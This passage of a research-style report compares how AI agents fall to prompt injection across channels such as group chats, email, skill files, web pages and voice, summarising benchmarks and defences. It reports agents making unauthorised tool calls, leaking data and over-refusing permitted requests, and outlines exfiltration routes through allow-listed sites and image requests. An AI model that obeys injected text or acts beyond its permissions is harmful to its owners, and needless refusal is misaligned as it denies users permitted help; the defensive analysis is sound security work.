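Uᵢ(a) measures how well action a serves person i, wᵢ is that person's priority, and F is the set of actions the organisation's rules permit. Revealing someone's salary to an unauthorised colleague is outside F, so the agent should refuse to do it however many people would benefit. This formula requires priorities and permissions for each person, whereas the instruction hierarchy ranks the labels on messages.

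The researchers tested 26 models, using simulated employees with different jobs and levels of authority. In one test, the model received several requests, some of them conflicting, and had to choose which to accept. In another, it had to protect confidential information while authorised and unauthorised people asked for it. The table gives results for five models, and its first column is an F1 score out of 100.

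| Model | Choosing the right requests | Protecting information | Helping authorised people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

Either of the last two columns can mislead on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed almost nothing to unauthorised people, but it often failed to help those who were entitled to an answer. An owner who saw only its score for protecting information would think the problem was solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite weakness, and GLM-5.3 came closest to both protecting information and helping authorised people.

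Conflicts between people's instructions made the models less accurate even at carrying out requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when the instructions agreed to 86.8% when they conflicted. The models also tended to protect information less well as conversations grew longer. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting information fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth, so a single test question at the start would have overstated its performance.

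These tests mostly measure confusion among legitimate speakers. The access test did include people who falsely claimed authorisation, but the model always received each person's true role and level of authority, so it did not have to detect a false name like the one on Discord. A working agent with less reliable information about its users could do worse. The employees were also simulated, and real organisations have less tidy rules about who outranks whom.

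### Voice and the problem of address

In a text chat, the harness can require people to mention the agent before it responds. A voice agent in a kitchen or meeting room may hear everything, including conversations between other people. Xiong and colleagues tested whether such agents stay silent when they should by playing them recorded conversations in English and Mandarin. They stopped some recordings before anyone had spoken to the agent, so the correct response was to say nothing.

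In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded anyway in 21.5% of these tests, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 48.2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the second-best score for handling requests correctly, so a model that handled requests well could still respond when it shouldn't have. Every open-weight model responded in at least 66.1% of the tests, except one that rarely said anything.

An unwanted spoken reply is usually just annoying, but an agent with tools might act on something one person said to another. Some models also treated silence as consent. When one person requested an action that another person controlled, and the second person never gave an opinion, open-weight models went ahead 28.6% of the time. They did so 33.3% of the time when given a written transcript that named every speaker, so better audio processing would not have fixed the problem.

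*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents in live conversations with groups of simulated people. It has 408 cases in which agents can use tools, covering tasks such as rebooking flights and controlling a shared smart home. Each tool call had to name the person requesting it, but the tools accepted whatever name the agent gave without checking it against the voice.

Four commercial agents took part in these cases. Depending on the agent, between 21.8% and 71.8% of the conversations included at least one unauthorised tool call, meaning that the person named or the action taken did not match what the speaker wanted and had permission to do. Many of these conversations still reached the right result, so a test that looked only at the outcome would have missed the problem:

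| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with no unauthorised call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 65.4% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 65.0% | 46.8% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 57.6% | 46.6% |
| Seeduplex 3.0 | 50.0% | 26.0% |

In one conversation at a restaurant, Gemini 3.8 Live was too permissive with one guest and too strict with another. When a guest with no permission to use any tools asked how many people the booking was for, it looked up the reservation twice under a second guest's name. It also refused a third guest's request to split the bill by item, although that guest had permission to make it.

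These percentages are shares of whole conversations, and a longer conversation gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. They are not attack success rates, because the simulated guests were not trying to deceive anyone. But an attacker could exploit the same weakness, because a tool that relies on the agent to identify who is asking offers no protection when the agent is wrong.

The four agents' success rates were between a fifth and nearly a third lower in groups of four to seven people than in groups of two or three. Xiong and colleagues found no clear difference between two and three speakers, which suggests that tests with very small groups may miss the problem.

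Lin and colleagues also gave MiniCPM-o 4.5, the best open-weight model in their tests, the correct speaker, addressee and owner of each request. They did this on tasks without tools, after removing overlapping speech. The extra information raised the success rate only from 26.8% to 29.6%. The model still failed most tasks because it also had to keep track of several people's requests and decide which of them it could carry out. The commercial agents are much stronger and might make better use of the same information.

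## Measured exposure compared across channels

Most of the tests described so far covered a single channel. To compare channels fairly, researchers would have to send the same attacks to the same agent through different channels. Three public studies come close: the *LivePI* and *CLAWSAFETY* benchmarks, and the security company Gray Swan's public competition, described earlier. AI developers also publish some of their own results. Attack success rates range from 0% to 100%, and one model's rate for email was ten times higher in one benchmark than in the other.

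### Seven ways into one agent

Zhao and colleagues attacked an OpenClaw agent through seven "surfaces", their term for places where an attacker's text can enter. Three were group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The others were a Gmail inbox, a to-do list saved on the agent's computer, a programming tutorial on a public web page, and links to a code repository. The agent ran on a cloud server with live test accounts and a real cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance, so a successful attack had real effects, such as an outgoing email or a disabled firewall. The researchers checked for these effects, and a language model judged each run from its full record.

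The benchmark has 169 cases. Seven surfaces, twelve kinds of attack and five harmful goals would allow 420 combinations, but not every kind of attack suits every surface. Each group chat has five cases, which are the plain requests described earlier. The inbox, the to-do list and the tutorial have 50 cases each, which combine ten ways of disguising an instruction with the five goals. The repository has four cases.

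| Surface | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Repository links | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Local to-do list | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Public web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

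The totals in the bottom row depend heavily on how many cases each surface has. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18 of 169 cases (10.7%), and 15 of those 18 were in group chat. Without group chat, its rate falls to 3 in 154 (1.9%), while GLM-5's falls much less, from 27.8% to 20.8%. GLM-5's rate is therefore 2.6 times Opus's with group chat included and more than ten times without it. Weighting the five rows equally would raise Opus's rate to 30.4%. Each of these totals is correct, but the email row is more useful to an owner whose agent only reads email.

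The repository row measures something different from the other rows because the agent installed or imported a package whose code did the harm as soon as it ran. A model could therefore have failed these cases without obeying any injected instruction. Four cases are also too few for a reliable percentage. An attack with a true success rate of 47% would succeed in all four about one time in 20. Without the repository and group-chat cases, Opus followed one of the 150 remaining injections and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 31.

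A zero in the table is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 6%, because at that rate all 50 attacks would still fail about one time in 20. Zhao and colleagues ran each case only once per model. The 50 cases on a surface share ten disguises, so they provide less information than 50 unrelated attacks would. The researchers chose those ten disguises from a collection of 77 after pilot runs. If they favoured disguises that worked, the rates overstate what a randomly chosen attack would achieve.

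### Skill files, email and web pages at work

CLAWSAFETY, by Wei and colleagues, has 120 cases set in five simulated workplaces: software engineering, finance, healthcare, law and server administration. In each case the attacker controls one skill file, email or web page that the agent reads. Each combination of workplace and channel has eight cases.

Each conversation runs up to 64 turns, and the agent does more than 40 turns of ordinary work before it encounters the hostile content. The user then asks for reports, email drafts and checklists in sixteen ways, and each request gives the agent another chance to leak data or pass on the attacker's false information. The researchers ran each case three times on seven pairings of model and harness, for a total of 2,520 runs, and said they used the majority outcome.

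| Model and harness | Skill file | Email | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenClaw | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 on OpenClaw | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 on OpenClaw | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.1 on OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% |
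| Average of the seven | 69.4% | 60.5% | 38.4% |

The average counts Sonnet 4.6 three times, because it was the only model tested on all three harnesses. For OpenClaw alone, the averages are 75.5% for skill files, 60.5% for email and 43.0% for web pages.

All five models on OpenClaw were most vulnerable to skill files and least vulnerable to web pages. Wei and colleagues attribute this to trust, arguing that an agent treats a skill file as its own operating procedure, judges an email by its apparent sender, and treats a web page as outside material. This is plausible, but the researchers refined the attacks separately for each channel and used the same attacks on every model. The consistent order could therefore be partly due to better-made skill-file attacks.

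The ranking of channels changed with the harness. On Nanobot, a lightweight agent program, email attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded more often than skill-file attacks. On NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed version of OpenClaw, the two were equal. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the pairing of model and harness, not on the model alone. The evidence for the reversal is thin, however. With 40 cases per channel, skill files led email by four cases on OpenClaw, and email led by five on Nanobot. (Some of the percentages for Nanobot and NemoClaw don't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 40, so the researchers may have counted them differently.) The finding that web pages had the lowest success rate is firmer, because it held in all seven pairings.

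The averages also combine different kinds of harm. On OpenClaw, Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded a credential or carried out a destructive action, but it leaked data in 65% of the cases where that was the attacker's goal. GPT-5.1 leaked data in 93% of those cases, and attacks meant to obtain credentials or cause destruction succeeded against it 60% to 63% of the time. Two channels with the same success rate can therefore pose very different risks to an owner, depending on what the attacker wants.

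### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan held its competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the 13 targets. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Participants did not know which model they were attacking.

The study groups its 41 scenarios by type of agent instead of by channel. Eighteen scenarios involved tool-use agents doing tasks such as shopping, healthcare and home automation, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved computer-use agents. Injection attempts succeeded 4.82% of the time against tool-use agents, 3.13% against computer-use agents and 2.51% against coding agents.

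This order does not hold for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable in computer use (1.1%) than in tool use (0.6%), and so was Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% against 8.9%). Three models could not read images, so only the tool-use and coding figures include them. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding had the lowest rate because they based its scenarios on transcripts from real coding agents, which may resemble the models' safety training. If so, the low rate partly reflects the test's design.

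The published error margins are narrow, at about ±0.14 percentage points for tool use, but they are calculated as if each attempt were independent. Participants often repeated or adapted attacks that had worked, and they chose which models and scenarios to attack, so the real uncertainty about how the three types of agent compare is larger.

The 2.51% for coding agents and the 60.5% for email in CLAWSAFETY have different denominators, which is the main reason they don't show that coding agents are far safer. If an attacker tries 39 versions of an injection that fail and then a 40th that works, this counts in the competition as one success in 40 attempts, or 2.5%. A benchmark developed through the same trials but including only the 40th version would report 100%.

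The competition's data show the size of this effect. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and ran them again on every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack success rate rose from 8.5% in the competition to 45% in this replay, and Opus 4.5's rose from 0.5% to 2.5%. The rates rose for the same models because the researchers had removed the failed experiments from the denominator.

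Participants also knew the task in advance, which made attacks easier, but they had to hide most attacks, which made them harder. The agent had only one turn in which to fail, whereas CLAWSAFETY gave it many. No simple conversion can correct for all of these differences.

In the replay, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Someone who sends an injection to a public inbox usually doesn't know which model will read it, but an attack developed against a strong model has a reasonable chance of working on most others.

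### Per-surface results from developers

Some developers report prompt-injection tests in their system cards. Anthropic reports separate results for coding, computer use and browser use. One of its cards also covers a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks.

Prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. The result also applies only to the attacks tested, and Chen and colleagues found that browser attacks work much better when the attacker can revise them after each failure. Anthropic reported in the system card that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 more in resisting prompt injection than in any other area of agent safety, and that it did so on all three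 surfaces.

Older results show how quickly these figures have changed, especially for computer use. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, without added safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the later Mythos Preview's model card, reports an equivalent figure of about 0.4% for that model, and one success in 148 for browser use without safeguards.

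A model's resistance to injected instructions can differ sharply between channels. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment, even when the attacker had 200 attempts. In computer use, the attack success rate reached 78.6% with 200 attempts. An organisation that saw only the coding result would have badly underestimated the risk of letting the model control a desktop.

Safeguards around the model, such as classifiers that screen what it reads, reduced successful attacks by very different amounts. In computer use, they lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, so they may rest on a small number of scenarios. For browser use, an earlier set of tests by Anthropic measured the share of individual attacks that worked when an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. The rate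 for Opus 4.5 was 8.0% with no safeguards, 7.6% with the original ones and 1.4% with an improved set. For the other three models tested, the rates were 12.0% to 13.8% without safeguards and 1.9% to 2.4% with the improved set. In these browser tests, the improved safeguards lowered the rate more than switching from the weakest model to the strongest did.

Comparing results from successive system cards is risky because developers revise their tests. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) quotes attack success rates of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The earlier Opus 4.6 had scored zero, but Anthropic may have used a stronger attacker against Opus 4.8. Robustness has also not risen with every release. Anthropic placed Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, between Opus 4.8 and the older Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests.

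An outside benchmark, maintained by Gray Swan, avoids part of this problem. The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ mainly in their safeguards against misuse, so a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point probably means little. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is more substantial, but an owner can't tell from a combined score which surface improved.

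These figures stop at Opus 5, and Anthropic has released newer models since. The latest is Fable 5.2, announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its card again has a section on prompt injection in agents. Anyone choosing a model for a particular channel should start with the current card, since the computer-use results show that figures can go out of date within months.

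Not every developer breaks down its results this way. In a February 2026 headline about the Opus 4.6 card, VentureBeat singled out "one AI developer" for publishing its numbers. The technical report for Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection AI, gives a success rate for each benchmark but not for each channel. Without separate figures, a buyer cannot tell whether a low average hides a vulnerable channel, as it would have for Opus 4.6.

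### A fixed attack and a persistent one

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of one model against both a fixed attack and an attacker that keeps trying. For the fixed attack, the company adapted two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, to run in its own harness, Mirror. In each episode, a tool result contained the same kind of message, written to look as if it came from the user, that asked the agent to do something for the attacker. The company tested each model on 949 AgentDojo episodes and 560 AgentDyn episodes.

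Reflection AI ran every model with and without a short policy in the developer's instructions. The policy told the agent to treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them. The table shows the results for six of the eleven models.

| Model | AgentDojo version | With policy | AgentDyn version | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
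| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

Beam and Muse Glimmer had similar attack success rates on one benchmark and very different rates on the other, even though the harness and the attack were the same. The tasks around an injection evidently matter too. A low rate can also partly reflect a model's failure to act at all, as Reflection AI notes of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which completed only 21.7% of the ordinary tasks in the AgentDyn version.

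The zeros in this table cover a single fixed message. For a harder test, Reflection AI hired Gray Swan, which used Shade, an automated attacker trained on many strategies, including real attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. Gray Swan collected 85 records of coding and personal agents at work and chose a place in each where an outsider could plausibly have added text. It then replayed the records with Beam as the agent and allowed up to 200 Shade attempts per scenario. Some tests ran in OpenClaw and the rest in Gray Swan's own harness.

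Reflection AI distinguishes the attack success rate, the share of single attempts that work, from the break rate, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. Other reports often blur the two. Shade's injections rarely succeeded on a single attempt, so Beam looks fairly robust by attack success rate. But a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios, so judged by break rate, most of Beam's deployments would eventually fail against this attacker.

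There are two reasons not to rank Beam against other models on these results. Replaying another model's record on Beam can produce odd behaviour, since Beam might never have taken the earlier steps itself. Gray Swan also trained the injection attacker against Claude models, so its attacks may be less well suited to Beam, and an attacker trained against Beam could do better.

### What the rankings share and why they differ

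The table lists the published rankings. The LivePI percentages combine all five models. Rates are not comparable across rows.

| Source | Order from most to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Group chat 100%, repository links 90%, local to-do list 25%, email 9%, web tutorial 4% |
| Wei and colleagues, OpenClaw only | Skill files 75.5%, email 60.5%, web pages 43.0% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Tool use 4.8%, computer use 3.1%, coding 2.5% |
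| Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts, as VentureBeat reported | Computer use 78.6%, coding 0% |

Injections in web pages succeeded less often than injections in email in both benchmarks that tested the two channels, although Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception in LivePI. Computer-use agents were more vulnerable than coding agents in both sets of results that covered them. Attacks also tended to work best in places where an agent would normally find instructions for its work, such as a skill file, a task list or a message addressed to it.

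The sizes of the gaps are much less stable than the order. Both benchmarks tested Kimi K2.5 on OpenClaw, in versions numbered only twelve days apart. Email attacks succeeded 6% of the time in LivePI and 60% in CLAWSAFETY. For web content, the rates were 0% and 45%. The model, the harness and the general type of channel were the same, so the difference must come from the attacks, the surrounding tasks or the scoring.

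The attacks differed in how well they fitted the agent's work. LivePI's emails contained requests for things like a cryptocurrency transfer, when the owner had only asked the agent to check recent mail and reply. CLAWSAFETY's emails seemed to come from colleagues, discussed the work in progress and arrived late in a long conversation. LivePI is probably more informative for an owner worried about mass-produced injections, and CLAWSAFETY for one who might attract an attacker familiar with the company.

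The number of attempts an attacker gets can matter more than the channel. Computer-use attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and more than four times as often with 200. For CLAWSAFETY's models, the difference between email and web pages was never that large, and LivePI allowed only one attempt per case. A channel where an attacker can try repeatedly, such as a public inbox, may therefore be more dangerous than one with a somewhat higher success rate per attempt.

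The choice of model affects exposure far more in some channels than in others. In LivePI, the success rate of injections through the to-do list ranged from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 50% for GLM-5, while injections through group chat succeeded against every model. GLM-5 was among the better models at resisting injections through email, so a single robustness score would not have revealed its weakness with local files.

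Role labels probably contributed to the group-chat result, but they cannot explain the rest of LivePI's order. The inbox, the to-do list and the tutorial all reached the model as tool results, and their injections used the same ten disguises and five goals. Yet GLM-5 followed half of the injections in the to-do list and none in the tutorial. The owner's request may be part of the reason, because the owner had asked the agent to complete the items on the list, which made an extra item look like part of the job. But the owner had also asked it to follow the tutorial's steps, so the models may just have given more weight to a file on their own computer than to a stranger's page.

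Scoring rules can change how channels rank as well as their measured attack success rates. LivePI counts an attack as successful only if it fully achieves the attacker's goal, and some of its goals take several steps. If attacks through emails tended to be partly completed and attacks through documents fully completed, counting partial obedience would narrow the gap between the two channels. Reflection AI graded the user's task separately from the attacker's, which at least shows when an agent did both.

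These percentages don't measure how often hostile content arrives, so a channel with a low attack success rate can still cause most of an owner's incidents.

### How a low rate adds up

Suppose that each hostile item an agent reads has the same chance p of succeeding, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that every one of n items fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

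1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.5% and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.367, or about 63%. The table gives the result for other values.

| Success rate per hostile item | 10 items | 50 items | 200 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 98.2% | over 99.9% |

When the numbers are small, the risk is close to n times p. Here n counts only hostile items, so receiving 200 ordinary emails does not expose an owner to a 63% risk. The rate p also has to fit the situation. Opus 4.5's 0.5% rate in the competition includes well-informed attackers' failed experiments, whereas an ordinary fraudster would know less but might send only an attack that had already worked elsewhere.

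The weakest assumption is that attempts are independent, because some agents and tasks resist almost every attack while others fail easily. If each computer-use attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 17 attempts would have given a 96% chance of at least one success. The measured rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, which suggests that every attempt failed in some of the scenarios.

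In an extreme case, one of 200 owners has an agent that obeys every injection, and the other 199 have agents that obey none. The average success rate is still 0.5%. If each agent receives 200 hostile items, a randomly chosen owner has a 0.5% chance of suffering at least one success, compared with 63% if every agent had the same 0.5% success rate. The expected number of successes per owner is one in both cases, but in the extreme case one owner suffers all 200.

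Attackers who learn from their failures raise the risk instead, because p increases as they adapt. The browser tests by Chen and colleagues show both effects, and in each case the formula is wrong by more than a factor of two. The original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 0.5% of tasks. At that rate, 64 independent attempts would succeed at least once on 27% of tasks, but the adapting attacker, with up to 64 attempts, succeeded on 65.2%. Against Sonnet 5, the original injections succeeded on 2.1% of tasks, so the formula gives 74%, but the attacker reached only 30.7%.

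## Safeguards that work across channels

The lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out can occur on any channel. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises people who combine tools to avoid having all three together. An owner can remove whichever one the task needs least, which prevents data theft even if the model obeys every injection it reads.

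Companies have usually fixed such leaks by blocking the route through which data left the system. Someone who connects tools from several companies to one agent can't rely on this, because no single company controls the combination.

### From the trifecta to the Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft. An agent that deletes files or makes a payment on a stranger's instructions does harm without leaking anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases too. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

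- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the wider scope but later added the objection that an agent with only two of the properties can still be dangerous. An agent that reads untrusted content and can change things can do harm without access to private data. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes such a case, a simulated society with no private data where every agent read what the others said and had tools for committing crimes. Meta also warns that following the rule is not enough by itself and doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as false information in an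 answer.

The rule applies to a session, and an agent can move between permitted combinations during that session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. But if the agent saves a note from a hostile page to memory, the note brings untrusted content into any later session that loads it.

The table applies the rule to four common setups.

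| Setup | Untrusted content | Private data | Power to act or send | Most practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-chat bot | Other members' messages | The owner's files and mail, if connected | Posts to the group, plus any tools | Keep the owner's accounts out of group sessions |
| Inbox assistant | Any incoming email | The rest of the mailbox | Sends, forwards and deletes | Approve recipients in advance or review each message |
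| Logged-in browser agent | Any page it opens | Every account the owner is logged in to | Submits forms, posts and requests pages | Use a logged-out session, or confirm each action |
| Read-only API summariser | The document | Whatever the developer adds | None, if the program displays plain text | Keep it read-only |

An inbox assistant gets untrusted content and private data from the same mailbox, so an owner can't easily remove one and keep the other. Meta suggests either letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Restricting what it sends suits most people better, since they need mail from strangers.

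For a browser agent, reading and sending are hard to separate, because even a request for a page can carry data in its address. The travel assistant in Meta's example may visit only addresses that trusted sources return, not ones it has constructed itself. The summariser has at most two of the properties, but it gains the third if the program that displays its summary loads images from external servers.

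### Labels and filters

The easiest safeguard is to label content by source, using a message role, markers around outside text or an instruction to treat that text as data. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents. On a subset of cases in which attacks often worked, stricter instructions reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. The loss of performance on ordinary tasks varied between models.

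Labels work poorly in group chats because none of the standard roles grants partial authority. They also fail on pasted text because most schemes trust the user's whole message, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

A label can identify the source of an instruction accurately and still be too crude to show whether the user authorised it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe. The user has authorised the recipe's steps, within the scope of that task. If a page of installation instructions includes a step to read the owner's mail, that step has the same source and label as the others, so something else has to establish that reading mail is not part of installing a program.

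Input filters try to remove or flag hostile text before the model reads it. They can stop known and clumsy attacks, but they require extra computation and raise false alarms. With existing guard models, which are classifiers built mainly to screen chats, about 44% of attacks still succeeded in the same subset of INFUSE cases. Filters are especially poorly suited to mail and code repositories, because both are full of legitimate instructions. Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, where an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

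*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attackers who could adapt to each defence and spend considerable resources succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. This measures the worst case, and an ordinary fraudster would rarely make the same effort. But a low success rate against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who has studied it.

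### Separating reading from acting

A stricter approach keeps untrusted text away from any model that can act. One model plans the work and calls the tools. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and answers the planner's questions about it.

*Trident* (2026) adds a third model, which writes the rules for the task from the owner's request and never receives the planner's proposals or any tool results. The planner requests information from the reading model in a format fixed in advance, and an ordinary program checks every model's output. Suppose a caterer's email contains an instruction to pay a particular account. That instruction never reaches the planner, which can receive only a number if it has requested the amount due.

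Separation stops outside text from choosing the agent's next action, but an attacker who writes the invoice can still put the wrong amount or account number on it. For a payment, the harness also has to compare the account number with one the owner already has on record.

Separation can make agents slower and less capable. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, a well-known system of this kind, solved 77% of tasks on AgentDojo and used about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, which solved 84%. AgentDojo simulates office, banking and travel work, where the agent can often plan its steps in advance. Separation works less well for browsing and debugging, because the agent may not know what to do next until it has read a page or an error message.

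*Twin Agent* (2026) relaxes the separation for such tasks. One agent explores the untrusted material and sends short hints to a second agent that does the work. The developer can set how much the hints may contain. Longer hints make the system more useful but somewhat less secure. In tests, the design preserved much of the original agent's performance and substantially reduced successful attacks. It offers no formal guarantee, however, because a hint could itself carry an injected instruction.

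### Checking tool calls against fixed rules

The harness can also let the model read everything but check its actions. Ordinary code compares each tool call with rules, such as a list of people the agent may pay. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a monitor also withdraws some tools once the agent reads untrusted content, and returns them after new trusted input or in a fresh session. This automatically enforces something close to the Rule of Two, so the owner doesn't have to choose one combination for the whole day.

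Such rules can stop a forbidden action however persuasive the injection was, but not a misleading answer or a harmful action that the rules permit. Somebody also has to write them, and strict rules block legitimate work that the writer did not foresee.

Progent, a system that checks calls in this way, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% in its developers' tests. When Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to defeat Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. Because they tested only one weak model and one handwritten kind of attack, they say the result is consistent with fixed rules being harder to defeat than detectors but does not prove it. They also note that nobody has yet tested this class of defence as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues tested the others.

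Rules work best with narrow tools. A payment tool takes a recipient and an amount, which code can check. The agents in INFUSE did everything by running commands, so a single tool could read a file, install a package or contact an unknown server. Code that enforces a rule on that tool has to determine what each command will do.

### LivePI's two-layer defence

Zhao and colleagues combined filtering with tool-call rules to defend the OpenClaw agent they had attacked in LivePI. The filter checks text for patterns typical of injection before the model reads it. A separate gate then allows or blocks each tool call, or holds it for review, based on the call's arguments, any warning from the filter and whether the agent has already read suspicious content in that session.

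With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, 46 of the 169 attacks succeeded without the defence and none succeeded with it. The researchers then gave the defended agent 123 ordinary tasks, which produced 899 tool calls. The defence blocked one call and sent eight to the owner for review, or about one every 15 tasks.

The zero is weak evidence about other attacks, because Zhao and colleagues wrote the rules for the attacks they were testing. Seven custom rules covered the test's targets, such as the wallet and its recovery information. The researchers don't claim general protection, and they ran the defended test with only one model. The custom rules also didn't cover many of the tools in the ordinary tasks, so an owner with more accounts to protect could expect more interruptions.

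The result also counts an attack as stopped if the defence sent it to a person, who could still have let it through.

### Restricting outbound traffic

In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison considers an agent's ability to send data out the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict without making the agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Injections can still reach the model and affect its answers. OpenAI's head of security described the mode as a tool for people at elevated risk, who would accept losing some functions. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

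A list of permitted sites is a weaker restriction, as the Superhuman leak showed. The list for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, included Anthropic's own API, and PromptArmor showed in January 2026 that an injection could make the agent upload files there to an attacker's account. The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public service that lets users set up a page and see the requests sent to it. In each case the agent contacted only approved sites. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* also describes how an email can leak data through image requests with or without a site list. It proposes stopping the agent from fetching images once it has read untrusted content.

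Limits on network access suit a summariser or a coding agent that rarely needs the internet, but they work poorly for a browser agent, which has to visit web pages. In email and group chat, an ordinary reply can carry data out, so blocking other network requests leaves the main route open. Even with no outside connection, an agent can still delete its owner's files.

### Asking a person

Human approval can stop actions that no fixed rule anticipated, because a person may know that a payment or a recipient makes no sense. The Rule of Two relies on human approval when a task needs all three properties. But evidence from Anthropic suggests that people are poor at reviewing frequent requests.

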